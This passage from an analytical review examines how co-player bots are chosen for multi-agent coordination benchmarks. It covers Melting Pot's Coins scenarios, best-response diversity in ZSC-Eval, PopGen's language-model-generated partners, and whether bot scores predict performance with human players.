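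The focal player could miss some of its own coins by making a detour to reach the bot's, but it can wait until one of the bot's coins lies on its way. The bot's script might also count coins differently from its description, so this calculation shows a weakness in the written rules that would need to be confirmed by running the scenario. An agent meeting the bot for the first time would have trouble finding the limit without exceeding it, but a developer who had read the rules could program the limit in advance.

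The trick should work equally well on the generous strong reciprocator, which has the same limit, but it fails with the harsh bots because they react to the first coin. At the invented rate, a focal player that took one coin from the harsh reciprocator and then cooperated through the 100 steps of punishment would gain 1 point and lose about 7.5.

The best responses to the generous and harsh bots may therefore differ, though not for the reason the designers give. The form of the punishment does not change the best response, because a player that responds well never triggers it. It affects only the scores of players that make mistakes.

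### Same behaviour, different answers

A set of bots can vary in two ways. It has variety by behaviour if the bots act differently, and variety by best response if focal players have to act differently to do well with each of them. The table shows why one doesn't guarantee the other. It gives the focal player's average points for each pair of coins, under the same assumptions as before:

| Focal player | With a cooperator | With a defector | With a harsh reciprocator |
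|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Always defects | 1.5 | 0 | About 0 |
| Better choice | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |

The cooperator and the defector behave differently, but the focal player's best response to both is the same. The cooperator and the harsh reciprocator call for different responses, but they behave identically as long as the focal player leaves their coins alone. To find out which one it has met, the focal player has to take a coin and see what happens. If it has met the reciprocator, it loses some points, and if it has met the cooperator, it learns that it can go on taking coins. An agent that scores well with both bots must have found out which was which, so this pair tests adaptation better than the cooperator and defector do.

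Bots that behave differently but call for the same response can still show whether an agent keeps doing the right thing when its surroundings look unfamiliar, which many trained agents fail to do. But an agent with one fixed habit can pass such a test, however many bots it includes.

### Choosing partners by their best responses

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, use variety by best response to choose test partners for Overcooked and a football game. They start with a method that resembles DeepMind's pseudo-rewards. Each candidate partner learns from the reward

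$$r_w = r + w \cdot \phi$$

where $r$ is the game's ordinary reward, $\phi$ records which events have just happened, such as picking up an onion, and $w$ contains a bonus or penalty for each event. Wang and colleagues draw the weights at random, but limit their size and the number of events they apply to. They keep the ordinary reward in the formula so that candidates don't learn to sabotage the game. A second agent trains alongside each candidate on the ordinary reward alone, and becomes an approximate best response to it.

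To choose among the candidates, Wang and colleagues count how often each event happens when each best response plays. They put the counts for candidate $i$ into a vector $\theta_i$ and calculate the similarity of every pair as $K_{ij} = \theta_i \cdot \theta_j$. They then search for the set of candidates whose matrix $K$ has the largest determinant. The determinant is zero if two best responses have the same counts, and it grows as the counts become less alike.

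Here is how this would work for three of the *Coins* bots. The counts are again averages for each pair of coins, when the focal player gives its best response:

| Bot | Coins the bot takes (its own, the focal player's) | Coins the best response takes (its own, the bot's) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | (0.5, 0) | (1, 0.5) |
| Defector | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Harsh reciprocator | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

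For two bots with counts $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the determinant is $(ad - bc)^2$. If we use the best responses, the determinant is 0.25 for the cooperator and the reciprocator and 0.0625 for the cooperator and the defector, so the method would rank the first pair higher, and that is the pair that requires different responses. If we use the bots' own behaviour, the determinant for the cooperator and the reciprocator is 0, and the method would reject them as duplicates.

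The example also shows a flaw in counting events. The best response to both the cooperator and the defector is to take every coin, so their determinant should be 0. It is slightly higher because the defector reaches some coins first, which changes the counts but not the focal player's policy.

Wang and colleagues applied both methods to their Overcooked candidates. Choosing partners by best response produced more varied best responses than choosing by behaviour, which is nearly guaranteed because the method maximizes that variety. A more useful result is that the chosen partners also behaved more differently from one another. They then added weaker, earlier checkpoints of the chosen partners, and scored an agent by dividing its return with each partner by the return of that partner's best response. As with DeepMind's exploiters, a poorly trained best response would make the agent look better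 than it is.

### What was wrong with earlier partners

Wang and colleagues also reviewed the partners that earlier Overcooked studies had used to test their agents. Many used partners trained by self-play. These partners behaved much like the populations that some of the tested agents had trained with, even when the two came from separate training runs, so they were hardly unfamiliar. Models trained to imitate people did not capture the variety of human play. Agents with random, untrained networks were unfamiliar but had no skill. Hand-written specialists were unfamiliar and varied, but they took a lot of work to create and were hard to adapt to new games.

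Wang and colleagues rated their own partners favourably on every criterion, and they did not include Melting Pot's bots. Puppets probably most resemble the hand-written specialists, with similar strengths and drawbacks. Bots that simply learned the game with a common algorithm, such as the V-MPO chefs in *Collaborative Cooking*, may be more familiar to populations trained with the same algorithm.

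A test with varied partners also needs a game in which they can behave differently. On two Overcooked maps, Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, agents trained by self-play did well, and the methods designed for unfamiliar partners differed little in performance. The differences grew on maps where players had to share space and pass ingredients in both directions, and on maps with several recipes. Melting Pot has versions of the first two maps, and adding better bots might not make them much more useful.

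### How many kinds of partner an agent needs to meet

The same question arises in training, where Melting Pot lets developers choose any partners except the test bots. If the same response works best with every training partner, an agent has no reason to learn another. *PopGen*, which appeared in October 2026, tries to prevent this by having a large language model invent the partners. The model writes descriptions of different ways to play, such as an "onion-to-pot master" in Overcooked, and turns each description into a program. Another model watches the program play and judges whether it fits the description, and an "advisor" model suggests corrections.

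*PopGen* tested the resulting agents with scripted partners specified without language models, including four in Overcooked. The agents trained with *PopGen* partners had the highest average reward in all four games, but in Overcooked and a game about choosing a meeting point, their error bars overlapped with those of CoMeDi, the best rival method. With their worst partner in Overcooked, they earned 31.2 on average, compared with 11.2 for CoMeDi. Their standard deviation over five training runs was 44.6, so this lead is also uncertain.

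The differences are clearer in how the agents divided the cooking. Those trained with *PopGen* partners split their work almost evenly between loading onions, starting the pot, collecting soup and serving it. For CoMeDi's agents, loading onions made up 68 per cent of the work. Agents trained with self-play partners never loaded any, because those partners mostly fetched the onions themselves.

A further experiment varied the number of different behaviours among eight training partners, using copies to fill the remaining places. With only one or two behaviours, every agent failed completely with at least one of the scripted partners. With three or more, the worst scores rose sharply, and the average reward levelled off after four. A few well-chosen partners may therefore be enough for a simple game. But the test had only four partners, and they varied only in ways the authors had thought of,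 as do most of Melting Pot's bots.

*PopGen* measures variety by comparing partners' written descriptions, so it could count two partners as different even if they need the same response. Its programs followed their descriptions fairly well, passing 66 per cent of checks, compared with 43 per cent for agents trained on rewards that a language model had written. DeepMind's researchers design their own rewards and reject bots that don't behave as intended, so their bots wouldn't necessarily do as badly as those agents.

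### Whether bots predict play with people

Agapiou and colleagues want Melting Pot to help make AI more compatible with people, so it matters whether an agent that does well with bots also does well with people. Wang and colleagues checked this for their own partners. They ranked five training methods by how well their agents played with people on two Overcooked maps, and compared the result with rankings from three kinds of artificial partner. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse:

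| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by best response | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Models that imitate people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Agents trained by self-play | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The choice of partners clearly affected which method looked best. On Counter Circuit, the COLE method came first with self-play partners but fourth with people. The correlations probably make all the partners look better than they are, because plain self-play came last in every ranking and was easy to place. Without that method, the correlation for self-play partners on Counter Circuit falls from 0.10 to −0.80, close to a complete reversal. The correlations for partners chosen by best response remain high, at 0.80 and 1.00, but four methods on two maps are a small sample.

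*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, also from October 2026, provides a little more evidence. It presents PIP, a method that trains an agent to estimate where an unseen partner is and what it will do next. In Burrito, a cooking game, PIP beat six other methods on all four maps when tested with 12 bots, chosen from 24 candidates by their best responses. In a separate study, 66 people each played with PIP and two of its rivals in random order. They earned the most with PIP and ranked it first most often. Of these three methods, PIP was therefore the best with both bots and people, a match that would happen by chance one time in three.

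Neither study compared people with Melting Pot's official bots. The 2023 contest doesn't show whether scores with those bots predict how well agents play with new partners, because its hidden scenarios may have reused old bots. A fairly simple direct test would be to rank a dozen agents by their scores with the official bots, rank them again by their scores with people or with agents from other laboratories, and compare the two rankings.

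### How recent papers use Melting Pot

The PIP paper did use the official bots, in a two-player version of the Melting Pot game *Coop Mining*. It tested each agent with a cooperator, a defector and a "mixed" bot, for 100 episodes each. PIP averaged 213.5 points, compared with 171.3 and 153.1 for the two rival methods.

In Burrito and Overcooked, the authors chose 12 partners because they needed different responses. In *Coop Mining*, they used the three bots supplied with Melting Pot. The three similar bots in *Coins* all need the same response, though *Coop Mining* has different rules and its bots may need more than one. The authors report a single average for all three bots, so a reader can't tell whether PIP did better with each of them or only with the cooperator. Running 300 episodes makes that average more precise but doesn't show how PIP would do with a fourth kind of partner.

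In *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) train agents on six Melting Pot substrates and test them on one scenario from each. This follows the benchmark's division between training and testing, but the choice of scenario can decide the result. In *Coins*, an agent that always defected would seem to do very well if researchers tested it only with the cooperator, and very badly if they tested it only with the harsh reciprocator. They would need at least these two scenarios to find out whether an agent adapts to its partner.

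Other researchers use the games for purposes that don't require unfamiliar bots. Hong (2026), in *One Policy, Infinite NPCs*, trains video-game characters to act according to written descriptions of their personalities, and applies the method to *Clean Up*, the open *Commons Harvest* map and a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. He mainly measures whether a model can match a character's moves to its description and how much different personalities change a character's actions. The model made the correct match 3.4 to 4.9 times as often as chance. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* takes the map from *Commons Harvest: Partnership* and gives the players new goals. These papers are too few to show how most researchers use the benchmark, but a good result on a Melting Pot substrate is evidence that agents can cope with unfamiliar co-players only if the test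 included such co-players.
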